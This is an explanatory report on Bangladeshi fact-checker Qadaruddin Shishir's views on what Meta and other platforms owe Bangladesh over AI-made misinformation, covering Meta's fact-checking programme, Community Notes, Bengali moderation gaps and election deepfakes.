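# Qadaruddin Shishir on what social media platforms owe Bangladesh over AI misinformation

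## Shishir's career and his ties to Meta's fact-checking programme

Qadaruddin Shishir is a Bangladeshi journalist and fact-checker. In 2017 he co-founded BD FactCheck, a website that debunks false claims. He later edited fact-checks on Bangladesh for the French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP), and he now runs an investigative outlet called The Dissent. In press interviews he has commented on what Facebook's owner, Meta, as well as YouTube and other platforms, should do about false content in Bangladesh, including images, audio and video made or altered with artificial intelligence (AI). These comments are few and mostly short. They are of interest partly because two of his employers, BOOM Bangladesh and AFP, checked posts for Meta under a scheme in which Meta pays its partners.

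Shishir's career spans a change of regime. On 7 January 2024 Bangladesh held a national election under Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister and leader of the Awami League. The main opposition, the Bangladesh Nationalist Party (BNP), boycotted it. GIJN's *Election Disinformation, Telegram Blackmailers, Water Lords* records that the opposition wanted a neutral caretaker government to oversee the vote. Deepfakes, AI-made or AI-altered media that show a real person saying or doing something they did not, already circulated in that campaign. A student-led uprising drove Hasina from office on 5 August 2024, and an interim administration under the Nobel laureate Muhammad Yunus took over. The next national election came on 12 February 2026, and Global Voices' *How artificial intelligence and synthetic reality shaped Bangladesh’s 2026 election* (2026) called it the country's first "AI-saturated" one.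 By 5 March the BNP's chairman, Tarique Rahman, was prime minister. BSS's *AI-generated video falsely attributing remarks to PM Tarique Rahman identified* (2026), a news agency report, gives him that title and describes a fake clip in which he seemed to say that the nation needed Hasina back.

Shishir and Zahed Arman founded BD FactCheck in early 2017 as a trial, prompted by alarm over fake news around the 2016 US election. Shishir described the early years in *Fact checking takes off in Bangladesh*, an interview that the Swedish journalism institute Fojo published in July 2020. The founders began as novices and took an extensive training course that Fojo ran with a Bangladeshi partner in 2018. That year the site checked rumours around two student movements, one over job quotas and one over road safety, and won a following among students. Shishir said older and religiously conservative people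 were the hardest to reach. By 2020 six people worked on the site, some of them volunteers, and Shishir had led it unpaid for two and a half years.

His paid work was elsewhere. In 2019 he was a reporter at Jamuna Television in Dhaka, and by mid-2020 he was leading the team at BOOM Bangladesh. BOOM was Facebook's first fact-checking partner in the country, where the programme opened on 19 April 2020, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Facebook launches third party fact checking program in Bangladesh* (2020). Baig (2021), in *Facebook adds AFP and Fact Watch to fact-checking program in Bangladesh*, reported that AFP and a local organisation, FactWatch, joined in May 2021. Shishir published a Bengali handbook on fact-checking and verification the same year, and by 2023 he was AFP's fact-check editor for Bangladesh. He later moved to The Dissent, though the evidence for this is thin. It consists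 of a short profile, BJIM's *Qadaruddin Shishir*, on the site of a journalists' association that he co-founded.

### How the fact-checking programme works

Under its third-party fact-checking programme, Meta pays outside organisations to rate posts on its platforms and then shows fewer people the posts they rate false. The clearest account by a partner is a comment that AFP sent in 2025 to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The comment was for a Philippine case but described AFP's general practice. AFP said it worked for the programme in 26 languages and put the number of partner organisations at around 80. In January 2025, Meta decided to end the programme in the United States but left it running elsewhere.

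Fact-checking starts with choosing a post to check. In many countries, Meta's software looks for likely misinformation, using signals such as users flagging a post as false or commenting that they doubt it. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, the company may show such a post lower in people's feeds before anyone has reviewed it. Fact-checkers also search for posts themselves, and AFP's staff seem to prefer this. They search for keywords in the local language to find several versions of one claim, and prioritise claims that are spreading widely and could do harm. They mostly leave small posts alone, because debunking an obscure rumour can bring it more readers. Meta's tool also suggests posts that resemble earlier fact-checks. AFP occasionally found this useful in the Philippines but did not rely on it much.

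Next comes the checking itself, which Meta leaves to the partner. A fact-checker may call sources, look up public data or establish where and when someone filmed a video. Then the fact-checker picks one of six ratings, which Meta defines in Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*:

- False: the content has no basis in fact. Fake quotes belong here, and so does a genuine photo or video offered as proof of an unrelated event.
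- Altered: someone has edited or synthesised an image, recording or video in a way that could mislead. A deepfake of a politician would normally fall here.
- Partly false: the content has some factual errors, or mixes true and false claims.
- Missing context: the content implies something false without stating it.
- Satire: the content is ironic or absurd, but a reasonable user might not see that at once.
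- True: the content has nothing inaccurate or misleading in it.

The second rating, "Altered", does not cover media that already carry one of Meta's AI labels (notices telling viewers that AI made or altered a post) or another clear sign that AI was involved. A fact-checker can still rate such a post if it also makes a separate false claim. Otherwise, a fabricated video with a proper label does not receive the "Altered" rating or its penalties.

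After a fact-checker rates a post, Meta attaches a notice with a link to the fact-checker's article, warns people who are about to share the post, and notifies those who already have. It sharply cuts the distribution of posts rated False or Altered and cuts that of Partly false posts less. A post rated Missing context normally gets a notice without being shown less in the feed, though Meta stops recommending it and bars it from advertisements. Software then looks for copies and treats exact or nearly exact ones the same way. It generally does not extend the notice to a post that makes the same claim in other words, because a small change of phrasing can change whether a claim is true. So if a forger puts a new headline on a fake photocard (a news graphic with a headline, a photo and an outlet's logo, common on Bangladeshi Facebook), a fact-checker may well have to find and rate it again.

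Accounts that repeatedly post False or Altered content face restrictions for 90 days. According to Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*, the company ranks all their posts lower, stops recommending them, and bars pages and groups among them from earning money or advertising.

The fact-checker cannot take a post down at any point in this chain. AFP told the Oversight Board that it had neither the aim nor the ability to do so. Meta handles removal separately, through content moderation under its own rules, and does not remove content merely because a partner has rated it false. Users can appeal a rating to the fact-checker, who lifts the penalty once the user has corrected the error.

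The other large gap is politicians' speech, which Meta does not let its partners rate. Partners can't rate opinion either, although Meta's *Fact-Checked Misinformation* allows a rating when supposed opinion rests on false information. AFP checks politicians' claims anyway and publishes the results on its own site, where they have no effect on the politician's post. PolitiFact, an American partner since the programme began in 2016, wrote in an article on iMEdD's site that Meta alone set the programme's scope and chose to exempt politicians. During an election, the exemption takes some of the most influential speakers out of the programme.

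It is hard to say how much good the programme does within those limits. AFP thinks its effect is crucial, and cites Meta's statement that 95% of people do not click through to a post once it carries a fact-check label. The figure is Meta's own and comes from a passage about Europe. It also measures only clicks, so it is little evidence of what people believed after seeing the label, and it doesn't cover people who saw the post before it was fact-checked.

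Shishir worked in Meta's fact-checking programme for two partners in turn, so he knows from experience how it divides the work between fact-checkers, who judge claims, and Meta, which decides how to act on their judgements. He also had a stake in the programme. In 2023, he said in The Business Standard's *Should you pursue fact-checking as a career in Bangladesh?* that fact-checkers who work with technology companies earn well, though he admitted he knew little about pay in Bangladesh. He did not expect the profession to grow much or to create thousands of jobs.

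That stake could lead him to go easy on Meta, or to favour remedies that involve paying more fact-checkers. Shishir told Fojo in 2020 that he saw no conflict between leading BD FactCheck and leading BOOM Bangladesh, as the two had different priorities and goals, but no known statement of his addresses Meta's payments to his employers. His BJIM profile lists the AFP and BOOM jobs as past, which makes the financial tie weaker now than it was in 2024.

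### The charge of partisanship

The Awami League, then in government, made the fullest attack on his impartiality in *BNP-Jamaat used Facebook to incite violence, instigate arson* (2024), which it published on its website that March. The party's main complaint was that Facebook had failed to curb incitement by the BNP and the Islamist party Jamaat-e-Islami, but much of the rest was about Shishir. It cited activists and journalists, some of them unnamed, who called him a hypocrite and accused him of spreading disinformation himself.

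The critics said that Shishir, in an article he wrote, had left out the BNP's long alliance with Jamaat and so made the party look more secular than it was. They alleged that he had used a Facebook post to call for US sanctions on Bangladeshi media before the election. They also accused him of not condemning videos on the BNP's pages that, in their view, incited arson and attacks on voters, and of attending a US embassy event alongside a talk-show host they considered a propagandist.

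None of this identifies a fact-check that he got wrong. The party did not give the title of the article it objected to or quote the Facebook post. It also accused him of breaching the aims of Meta's programme, quoting Meta's purpose of addressing "clear hoaxes", but that phrase describes what partners should rate and does not cover an opinion article under his own name. The sanctions post would matter most if the party described it fairly, because a fact-checker who campaigns for penalties against news outlets gives readers some reason to doubt his ratings of those outlets.

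The Awami League had also clashed with organisations that police disinformation. Global Voices' *Bangladesh* (2024) says that before the 2018 election Facebook took down pages that imitated respected news outlets to promote the ruling party. The article is about a later case, in which Meta accused the party and a think tank of running a network of inauthentic accounts. In September 2023, six months before the attack on Shishir, his employer, AFP, embarrassed the government with a report on more than 700 articles, most of them favourable to Hasina's policies, under 35 bylines that it could not match to real people. The report, carried by Prothom Alo as *Fake experts drive disinformation before Bangladesh polls*, found that one prolific author's portrait was of an Indian actor. In BenarNews' *Exposé about op-eds by dubious writers shocks Bangladeshi journalists*, the foreign minister denied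 that the government had ever hired such writers, and AFP did not establish who was behind them. AFP's report names no journalists, so there is no basis for crediting Shishir with it.

Motive doesn't settle whether the charge is true, so professional standards are also worth checking. Outside Europe, Meta accepts only partners certified by the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which assesses organisations against a code of principles. An assessor for the IFCN found that AFP was reliable and met most of those principles. The assessment covers only AFP's French and English sections, so it offers at best indirect support for the Bengali work that Shishir edited.

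*Qadaruddin Shishir*, his author page at The Daily Star, a leading English-language daily, lists his articles from 2019 to February 2024. He criticised Bangladeshi newspapers and television channels for false stories, eight of them about the 2022 football World Cup. He also wrote about disinformation used against journalists, the foreign observers of the January 2024 election, and India's treatment of people who expose disinformation. In one article he fact-checked the Indian outlet Firstpost, which had claimed without evidence that the BNP launched an "India Out" campaign.

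The columns on that list criticise the mainstream press as much as anyone. But no headline on it targets a falsehood from the BNP or Jamaat, and the Firstpost piece cleared the BNP of an accusation. The Awami League held power for that whole period, so the pattern fits a journalist who scrutinises whoever is in power, but it also fits one who leaned towards the opposition. Counting his AFP fact-checks by which party each false claim helped would be a much better test than a list of columns.

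### The attacks on Hindus in August 2024

Shishir's neutrality became harder to judge after Hasina's fall. Mobs attacked people and property across the country, and reports that Muslims were hunting down Hindus filled Indian news and social media. Much of this coverage was false. Global Voices' *How online disinformation fuels religious, ethnic and sociopolitical tensions* (2024) drew on 179 claims that six fact-checking organisations had debunked between 15 July and 9 August, and described a marked increase in misleading material from India.

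While still at AFP, Shishir spoke to at least two outlets. Rahman, in *Misinformation about Hindus being targeted in Bangladesh fuels Islamophobia fears*, quoted him as saying that angry mobs had attacked the Awami League's leaders and supporters, killing many, and had damaged homes and businesses of all communities in the process. He said the motive in most cases was political, not religious. He repeated this to Voice of America, whose report survives as Khabarhub's *Fact-checkers question accounts of ‘anti-Hindu’ violence in Bangladesh*, and added that some people in the crowds may only have wanted to loot.

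Shishir pointed to a fact-check of a viral post on X, which showed a burning house and claimed that it belonged to Liton Das, a Hindu who plays cricket for Bangladesh. Shishir said that Das's house had not burned. The house in the video belonged to Mashrafe Mortaza, a Muslim former cricketer and Awami League member of parliament, as the police confirmed. Under Meta's definitions the post would be rated "False" because it presented genuine footage as something else. Meta's programme does not cover X, so a rating would have reached only copies on Meta's own platforms. Dismislab, another Bangladeshi fact-checking organisation, checked an Indian channel's similar report that Islamists had burned a temple in Chittagong. The temple's caretaker said that nobody had attacked it, and that a mob had set fire to furniture from an Awami League office next door.

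These cases are limited evidence of what drove most of the attacks. Debunking a false report of an anti-Hindu attack removes one piece of evidence for religious motives, but it doesn't explain why mobs attacked the Hindu homes they did. Dismislab's lead researcher shared Shishir's interpretation, as did Gobinda Pramanik, secretary general of an alliance of Hindu organisations. Pramanik said the alliance had counted 278 vandalised Hindu properties and that mobs had hit five to seven times as many homes of Muslim Awami League supporters. Others were more worried. The Hindu Buddhist Christian Unity Council wrote on 9 August of deep apprehension among minorities across the country, and the new interim government said it had noted attacks on minorities in some places "with grave concern".

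Pramanik's numbers don't settle whether mobs targeted Hindus for their religion or their politics. Taken at face value, they would make Hindus the victims in between one in eight and one in six of the attacks he was comparing, while Hindus are about 8% of the population. But Hindus had overwhelmingly supported Hasina's party, the Awami League, so mobs hunting only for its supporters would also have hit Hindus more often than their share of the population. A mob may not have separated the two motives either. Shishir's "most" allowed for exceptions, but it was still an expert's judgement about motive, supported by much less evidence than his finding about whose house was on fire.

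## What Shishir asks of platforms, and who should press them

Shishir made his clearest demands in January 2025. On 7 January Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would drop its fact-checking partners in the United States. A week later the news agency UNB quoted Shishir, then AFP's fact-check editor for Bangladesh, as saying that ending fact-checking in "sensitive regions like South Asia could have devastating consequences". He called fact-checking indispensable in Bangladesh, where misinformation had set off communal violence. According to UNB's report, which The Daily Ittefaq carried as *How fact-checking can counter misinformation in Bangladesh* (2025), he also urged the Bangladeshi government to press Meta to expand its fact-checking, and criticised YouTube and similar platforms for having none. UNB paraphrased both points and gave no detail on what YouTube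 should build.

Shishir didn't say which violence he meant. Five months earlier he had argued that most of the attacks after Hasina's fall were political, so he was probably thinking of older episodes. In *Fake News: How to Fight It?*, a 2019 column for The Daily Star, he had written that minorities were often the victims of violence set off by fake news.

That column blamed the public, the media and the government for the spread of falsehoods, but not platforms. Shishir's main remedy was to teach media literacy in schools, as Finland does. His demands on platforms seem to have come later, perhaps because he had by then worked in Meta's programme, or simply because reporters asked him about it.

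He did criticise one effect of Facebook's design in 2023. In The Daily Star's *Disinformation as a tool against journalists*, he wrote that Meta shows posts with outside links to fewer people, so newsrooms post a photocard, which is a picture with an excerpt, and put the link in a comment. Prothom Alo did this with a story about food prices, and paired a photo of a boy with a quote from a labourer. Shishir called the pairing a mistake, which the paper corrected. A television channel then accused the paper of faking the quote, and complainants used the channel's report as evidence in two legal cases against the paper's journalists. Shishir did not ask Meta to change how it ranks links, though this practice probably helps to explain why photocards are so common and so easy to forge.

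Shishir's next known comments on platforms after his January 2025 demands date from late that year, when an AI-generated video was circulating. It showed a fictitious officer from the Rapid Action Battalion, an elite police unit, claiming to have proof that the BNP and an Islamist student group had planted bombs to discredit the Awami League. In The Business Standard's *Is Bangladesh prepared for AI-generated info wars in upcoming elections?*, Shishir distinguished the government's legal response from the platforms' self-regulation, which included "how quickly they will respond". He also said that some election disinformation came from abroad. A Bangladeshi court can do little about someone posting from another country, which is a practical reason to look to platforms.

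The same article credits Shishir with the view that Bangladesh has no comprehensive framework for the problem, and that building one would require journalists, technologists and human rights advocates as well as the government. The attribution is slightly uncertain because nearly identical sentences appear earlier in the article, without quotation marks, directly after a quote from Sumon Rahman, who heads media studies at the University of Liberal Arts Bangladesh. The view is more likely Shishir's than Rahman's, since the later passage credits it to Shishir by name, though it mostly paraphrases him and quotes only the call for a coordinated effort by all these groups.

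Other people are on record making several demands that would fit well with these, but Shishir is not. He has made no known statement on hiring Bengali-speaking moderators, on AI labels, or on the data that platforms should publish about small markets, although he may have written about them in The Dissent. His known remarks from August 2024 concern what had happened to Hindus, not what platforms owed the country. His only known comment on response times is the phrase above, which sets no deadline.

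Officials at the ICT ministry asked Meta for more human reviewers and more investment in Bengali-language AI, according to The Daily Star's 2025 report *Yunus urges Meta to find effective ways to combat disinformation*. The call for a law on AI labels in The Business Standard was the reporter's own. The nearest thing to a demand for transparency came from the Oversight Board, which wants Meta to give researchers data on how its new system of user-written notes performs.

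### Fact-checkers and Community Notes

Zuckerberg said he was dropping the American partners partly because fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had damaged trust, according to *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here’s how it affects PolitiFact* (Sanders, 2025). He also argued that Meta's complex moderation systems made too many errors, since wrongly censoring even 1% of posts would affect millions of people. UNB's *Meta ending fact-checking program, Zuckerberg announces* adds that he saw the recent US election as a "cultural tipping point" towards free speech and complained that governments and established media had pushed for more censorship.

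The argument about wrongful removals is weak against fact-checkers, who cannot remove anything, but stronger against Meta's own automated systems. The charge of bias is more serious, because a rating of "false" cuts a post's reach and a slanted fact-checker could do harm. Sanders, PolitiFact's editor-in-chief, replied that she did not recognise the censorious programme Meta described. AFP also rejects the charge and points to the independent assessors who review its work. Both had a financial interest in the programme, and only an audit of the ratings could settle whether they were biased.

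Meta's replacement is Community Notes, in which users write notes on posts and other users rate them as helpful or unhelpful. Software then scores each note on its support from raters who usually disagree with each other. Meta publishes a note only if its score passes a threshold and it breaks none of the company's rules.

Outside the United States, fact-checking has continued with less money. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, cites press reports that Meta had renewed partners' contracts for 2026 with less funding. Meta told the Board that its list of countries with partners was "subject to change periodically". Francisco (2026), in *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*, described a Mongolian centre that had depended on Meta for most of its revenue and was directly affected when Meta pulled back.

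In September 2026 Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. For now the public there cannot see the notes, and Meta is keeping its fact-checkers during the test (Loupia, *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine*, 2026). But Meta wants notes to become its standard way of adding context to misleading posts, and the Oversight Board has asked it to keep both notes and fact-checking (The Straits Times, *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*, 2026). Bangladesh is not in the test, and Meta has not taken the step there that Shishir warned about, though it looks more likely than when he spoke.

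The most direct comparison for judging how well notes would replace fact-checkers comes from the United States. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found a note on just 3.0% of the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had debunked since April 2025. On X, which has run such a system for longer, the figure was 20.5%. The Instagram posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and voter fraud in New York's mayoral election.

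Meta replied that on a given day it now labels twice as many American posts with notes as it did with fact-checks, and that its system is still young. Both sets of figures can be right, because users may be correcting many posts that AFP never looked at. Mantzarlis accepts that notes may cover more posts overall. But it matters to Shishir's argument which posts get corrected, because he is worried about rumours that lead to violence. Fact-checkers choose what to check partly by the harm it could do.

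Few proposed notes are published. AFP (2025), citing Meta's figures, told the Oversight Board that December that users submitted 15,000 notes in the first six months and Meta published 6% of them, or about 900. The total has since grown to more than 50,000, from 1.4 million contributors. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, treats these as published notes, which makes about one for every 28 contributors. He puts the share of notes that X publishes at around 10%. He coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, so he isn't neutral, but the numbers come from the platforms.

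Notes seem to work once they are posted. AFP cited a 2024 study of X in which a note cut resharing of a misleading post by 62%. AFP compared this with Meta's report that people in the European Union abandoned about 60% of their attempts to share fact-checked posts on Facebook. The two numbers measure different things, because some people would have abandoned the share even without a label. They give little reason to think a fact-check persuades people better than a note does.

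But the same study found that notes were slow compared with the spread of false posts, and that most misleading posts never got one. The British think tank Demos studied X during the UK riots of July and August 2024, an emergency close to the kind Shishir fears. It concluded that notes had failed to curb the false claims fuelling the crisis, partly because users mostly couldn't see them, according to VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation*. Fact-checks take time too, and none of these sources compares the speed of the two systems on the same rumours.

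There is less evidence on smaller languages. Submissions to the Oversight Board suggested that users of X are far less likely to rate notes in languages other than English, and that X is far less likely to publish them. They also warned of problems with machine translation and with posts that mix languages. The Board added that raters may understand "helpful" slightly differently in translation. None of this evidence measures how well notes work in Bengali. Bengali has far more speakers than many languages with these problems, which should help, but enough speakers from opposing political camps would have to volunteer as raters.

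Several of the Board's reasons for caution also apply to Bangladesh. The Board advised Meta to leave out, at first, countries with a history of large disinformation networks, since organised accounts could coordinate their ratings of notes. Meta tied one such network to the Awami League in 2024, and Global Voices reported that TikTok removed 2,358 accounts that year for a covert operation run from Bangladesh. The Board expects AI to make such networks easier to build.

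The Board was also worried about societies divided along more than one line. The software looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, and in Bangladesh that could mean supporters of the Awami League and of the BNP. Most people in both camps are Muslims. They might agree on a false note about Hindus, and the software would count this as consensus across a divide. Meta's *Community Notes PAO*, its reply of June 2026, accepted the Board's advice only in part. Meta promised to consider the criteria but did not say which countries it would leave out.

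Advertisements are another gap. AFP pointed out that Meta does not apply Community Notes to ads, whereas fact-checkers can rate scams and manipulated videos that run as ads. That protection has not always worked in Bangladesh. In *Debunked video resurfaces as ads on Meta platforms*, Raso found a video still running as an ad with the same false claim about a week after Dismislab had debunked it, even though Meta bans such ads.

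So Shishir had good grounds to say that Bangladesh would lose something that notes would not replace. It is much less certain that the loss would be "devastating". Meta's programme was running in August 2024, and false reports of attacks on Hindus still spread widely. FactWatch counted more misinformation that month than in any other month of 2024. The country has only 40 to 50 institutional fact-checkers for more than 170 million people, according to a study that the research organisation Digitally Right presented in November 2025. Indicator wrote in January 2026 that viral hoaxes had surged again in the United States after Meta dropped its partners there. But that doesn't show how much violence fact-checks prevent in Bangladesh, which no one seems to have measured.

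AFP proposed combining the two systems by letting fact-checkers write notes and fast-tracking those notes for publication. Shishir is not known to have commented on this proposal or on Community Notes.

### Who should press the platforms

Shishir had long distrusted the government when he asked it to press Meta. He wrote in 2019 that people linked to the government, and sometimes ministers, spread falsehoods about the opposition, which spread its own in return. He also warned that new laws against misinformation could make free speech even more fragile in developing democracies.

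He was harsher about the Digital Security Act, a 2018 law on online speech, in *Criminalising dissent*, a column for The Daily Star. He wrote it after members of the ruling party's student wing killed Abrar Fahad, a student who had posted his political opinions on Facebook. Shishir called the Act "draconian" and said the authorities had used it indiscriminately against critics. In his view, laws that criminalised dissent encouraged party loyalists to punish it themselves. He also quoted Amnesty International's objection that the Act let officials remove or block content without sufficient safeguards.

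Delhi police arrested Mohammed Zubair, co-founder of the fact-checking site Alt News, in June 2022 after a Twitter user complained that one of his tweets had hurt Hindu religious feelings. Shishir, who counted Alt News among his inspirations, argued in his Daily Star column *Exposing disinformation is a crime in Modi’s India* that the arrest's real purpose was to stop Zubair exposing hate campaigns by people close to the ruling party.

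Shishir has not explained how these views fit with his call for government pressure, but they can be reconciled. He asked the government to make Meta expand its fact-checking, which would leave posts up and let independent organisations judge what is false. Under the Digital Security Act, officials themselves could decide what was unacceptable and take down the post or prosecute its author. A government can insist that Meta fund more fact-checkers in Bangladesh without having any say in what they conclude.

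But a government strong enough to win more fact-checking from Meta could also use that strength to get its critics' posts removed. Hasina's government showed how this might happen. In 2024 Zunaid Ahmed Palak, the state minister for telecommunications and information technology, threatened Facebook, YouTube and TikTok with action if they did not help to curb rumours. He said the government would force them to open offices and data centres in Bangladesh and keep Bangladeshi data there, according to The Daily Star's *Social media platforms to face action if misinformation continues, warns Palak*.

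Some of Palak's complaints were reasonable. He said officials had repeatedly failed to reach Facebook's regional office, and the company earned money in Bangladesh without taking responsibility there. But local staff and data would also have given the police people to arrest and records to seize, and the government was already prosecuting people for their Facebook posts.

Sumon Rahman, who directs FactWatch, another of Meta's partners, thinks this history has weakened the government's bargaining position. He wants the government to bring Facebook and YouTube under regulatory oversight, but said in DigiBanglaTech's *Disinformation Dilemma* (2025) that the interim government had no leverage over the platforms because its predecessor had misused its authority and so lost the power to negotiate. In the same UNB report that quoted Shishir, Mofizur Rahman, a professor at Dhaka University, argued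 that both corporate and government influence compromise impartiality. He proposed an independent fact-checking commission, though it isn't clear who would pay for it.

The interim government could at least get meetings. Nine days after UNB published Shishir's appeal, Muhammad Yunus met Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, in Davos. Clegg said that the American decision would not apply to Bangladesh and that Meta would likely expand its verification work there, according to BSS's *CA urges Facebook to step up fight against misinformation* (2025). He also said that Meta would explore fact-checking by users, and offered Meta's help in drafting Bangladesh's new cyber security law. Accepting that help would be odd, since the law might regulate Meta.

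This was close to what Shishir wanted, but it is doubtful that pressure produced it. Zuckerberg had already said that the change would start in the United States, and Clegg gave Europe the same assurance. The later cuts to partners' funding also make his talk of scaling up seem less convincing, though the Oversight Board did not say how the cuts affected Bangladesh.

Yunus's complaints were narrower than Shishir's. He told Clegg that wealthy allies of Hasina were paying to spread lies about Bangladesh. The Daily Star's *Disinformation* reports that at another meeting he asked Meta's human rights director to address a campaign from certain countries to undermine the 2024 uprising. Both problems may well have been real, but they were also the ones that hurt his government most. A government that presses Meta only about falsehoods that hurt it will do little for the opposition or for fact-checkers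 who contradict it.

By late January 2026 the talks had become more practical. According to UNB's *Bangladesh, Meta to coordinate to curb election misinformation*, Yunus's special envoy, Lutfey Siddiqi, said that Meta wanted real-time contact with the government during the February election and was discussing its tools with the Election Commission. In serious situations, he said, Meta would help stop misinformation or shut down "provocative pages". He added that the two sides had settled an earlier dispute over Bangladesh's data protection ordinance. This suggests that Rahman may have underrated the state's leverage, since a law that affected Meta's data evidently got the company's attention.

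Siddiqi did not define "provocative", and a page can provoke people without containing anything false. He also did not mention a role for journalists, technologists or human rights advocates, whom Shishir is quoted as wanting in any framework. Meta officials had, however, met rights groups in Dhaka the year before. The arrangement also does not seem to have made Meta act fast enough. In March 2026 Amnesty International warned that Bangladesh could see more serious human rights abuses unless the company took timely action against harmful content on Facebook.

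## Whether platforms moderate Bengali content too little and too slowly

Amnesty assumes in its warning that Meta acts too slowly on harmful posts in Bangladesh, and Bangladeshi officials have also pressed the company to strengthen its moderation in Bengali, or Bangla. Shishir has mentioned response speed only in passing, so other people have made most of the case that platforms moderate Bengali content too little and too slowly. That case depends on how much capacity platforms have to moderate Bengali, how fast they act on reports, and what they disclose about either.

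### How much Bengali capacity platforms have

According to Meta's *Detecting violations*, over 15,000 people worldwide review Facebook and Instagram posts in more than 80 languages. That averages fewer than 200 reviewers per language, but the Bengali team could be much larger or smaller because Meta has no reason to divide reviewers evenly. Meta also tries to match reviewers to a country's culture, for example by assigning Mexican posts to Spanish speakers from Mexico rather than Spain.

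Bengali needs similar care because its speakers live on both sides of a border. *The implications of the Arabic case for Bangla content moderation on Facebook* (Hossain, 2023) builds on earlier research into how Meta mishandles Arabic, which also has many dialects and markets. Hossain, who teaches law in Dhaka, combined that research with evidence from key informants and what was known about moderation in Bengali. He concluded that Bengali moderation had improved since 2020, but that concerns remained about widespread errors that would restrict legitimate speech or leave up posts that could inflame ethnic or religious conflict.

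Hossain suggests that one cause may be that the Indian state of West Bengal has too much influence on how Meta moderates Bengali, and he calls for more research. He puts the number of Bengali speakers in India at more than 106 million. A reviewer from Kolkata might miss the dialect or politics of a post from Chittagong. A comparison with Arabic can suggest where to look for errors, but not how many there are. Hossain's work grew out of a 2022 fellowship from Digitally Right, so it describes the system before Meta loosened its moderation in January 2025.

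Reviewers may need to know recent slang to recognize a threat in Bengali. "Joy Bangla" means "victory to Bengal" and dates from the 1971 war of independence, but in recent years people on social media have used it as a verb meaning "destroy". Facebook users used it this way about two newspapers in December 2025, days before mobs burned their offices, according to an analysis by The Daily Star and Dismislab that Prothom Alo (2026) carried. Translation software could easily miss the threat, and so could a reviewer who knew only the older meaning.

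The European Union's election observers followed some 900 Facebook pages and nearly 300 TikTok accounts during the 2026 campaign and found similar problems. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Bangladesh 2026 Final Report* (2026) describes deceptive posts in a slang mix of Bengali and English, which automated systems struggled to detect. The observers also found more than 100 regional Facebook groups called "Protect Our Sisters", which portrayed Hindu and Christian men as sexual predators and called for retaliation. They collected 170 of the groups' posts by hand and classed nearly 95% as hate speech. Facebook did not remove the groups. Slang is a weaker excuse for that failure, since groups that share a name and post identical content should be fairly easy to find once someone has noticed one of them.

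Advertising is easier to study because Meta keeps a public library of ads, where outsiders can count some of the ones it misses. In *Undetected political ads slip through Meta's system as Bangladesh heads for elections*, Abrar reported that Dismislab found at least 502 ads there between 7 and 12 December 2025 that named a party or a political leader. Meta had failed to classify at least 41 of them, about 8%, as political. Thirty-two ads promoted a party or politician without the disclaimer Meta requires to show who paid.

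Dismislab also found at least 42 ads for T-shirts, hoodies, books and other goods with a party's name or logo. Meta had treated them as ordinary commercial ads, which broke its own rules. It took down one ad for BNP hoodies because it lacked a disclaimer, but a similar ad for hoodies with the logo of the party's youth wing kept running. An ad that Meta has not classified as political disappears from the ad library when its run ends, so nobody can check its content later.

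Abrar blames Meta's weak grasp of Bengali and of local politics. That may be right, but the study has no comparison with ads in another language, so it is hard to say whether missing 8% is unusually bad. The true share could also be higher, because a search for the names of parties and leaders won't find ads that leave them out. An earlier study by Digitally Right, from before the 2024 election, found that Meta both flagged irrelevant ads as political and missed ads from politicians. Hossain told Dismislab that such inconsistency could slow some candidates' ads while their rivals avoided the rules.

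### How fast platforms act

On 6 January 2024, the day before the national election, two Facebook videos appeared to show independent candidates withdrawing. Someone had animated still photographs of Abdullah Nahid Nigar, who was standing in Gaibandha-1, and Beauty Begum, who was standing in Bogura-2, and added computer-generated voices. Both women seemed to endorse another candidate, in very similar words. Two Facebook pages opened on the same day spread the clips, as Aman (2024) reported in *How disinformation played during the Bangladesh national election*. Comments such as "Good news" suggest some viewers believed them.

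Nigar won her seat. Begum lost by fewer than 3,000 votes, so about 1,500 voters switching from her to the winner would have been enough to decide the result. But nobody has shown how many voters saw the clip or changed their vote because of it, and BOOM (2024), Shishir's former employer, said it might be impossible to establish how much the video had affected her vote. Begum also said that a fake Facebook account in her name had announced her withdrawal, which makes the deepfake's effect harder to isolate.

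Neither BOOM nor Aman says when Meta removed these two clips, if it did. Meta had less than a day to act before polling began. Prateek Waghre of India's Internet Freedom Foundation told BOOM that platforms were unlikely to respond to such videos in time, partly because detection was still far from perfect. The case is therefore better evidence that platforms have little time to respond than that Meta was slow.

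*Deepfakes for $24 a month* (Parkin, 2023), a Financial Times report, described an earlier deepfake video in which Tarique Rahman seemed to suggest that the BNP "keep quiet" about Gaza to avoid displeasing the United States. Meta removed it after the newspaper asked for comment. A BNP official said that his party had asked Meta to take down such content but "most of the time they don't bother to reply". If he was right, Meta was more responsive to a foreign newspaper than to the party the videos targeted, though this was only one removal and the official did not say how many requests the party had made.

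The most serious complaints about slow moderation concern the attacks of December 2025. On the 18th, mobs in Dhaka set fire to the offices of The Daily Star and Prothom Alo, hours after the death of Sharif Osman Hadi, an activist and potential election candidate who had been shot six days earlier. The analysis by The Daily Star and Dismislab covered 3,064 Facebook posts from 13 to 19 December. As early as the 15th, a moderator of a group with more than 100,000 members called on people to burn both newspapers' offices.

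Most of the direct calls for violence came much later, between 11:30pm on the 18th and 1am, while the mobs were gathering or already attacking. At 12:20am Elias Hossain, an influencer based in the United States, announced that Prothom Alo was "done" and told everyone to go to The Daily Star. Attackers broke into its building about 15 minutes later and set fires that trapped 29 people. A response within an hour would have been too late for that post, but Meta had three days to deal with the earlier post.

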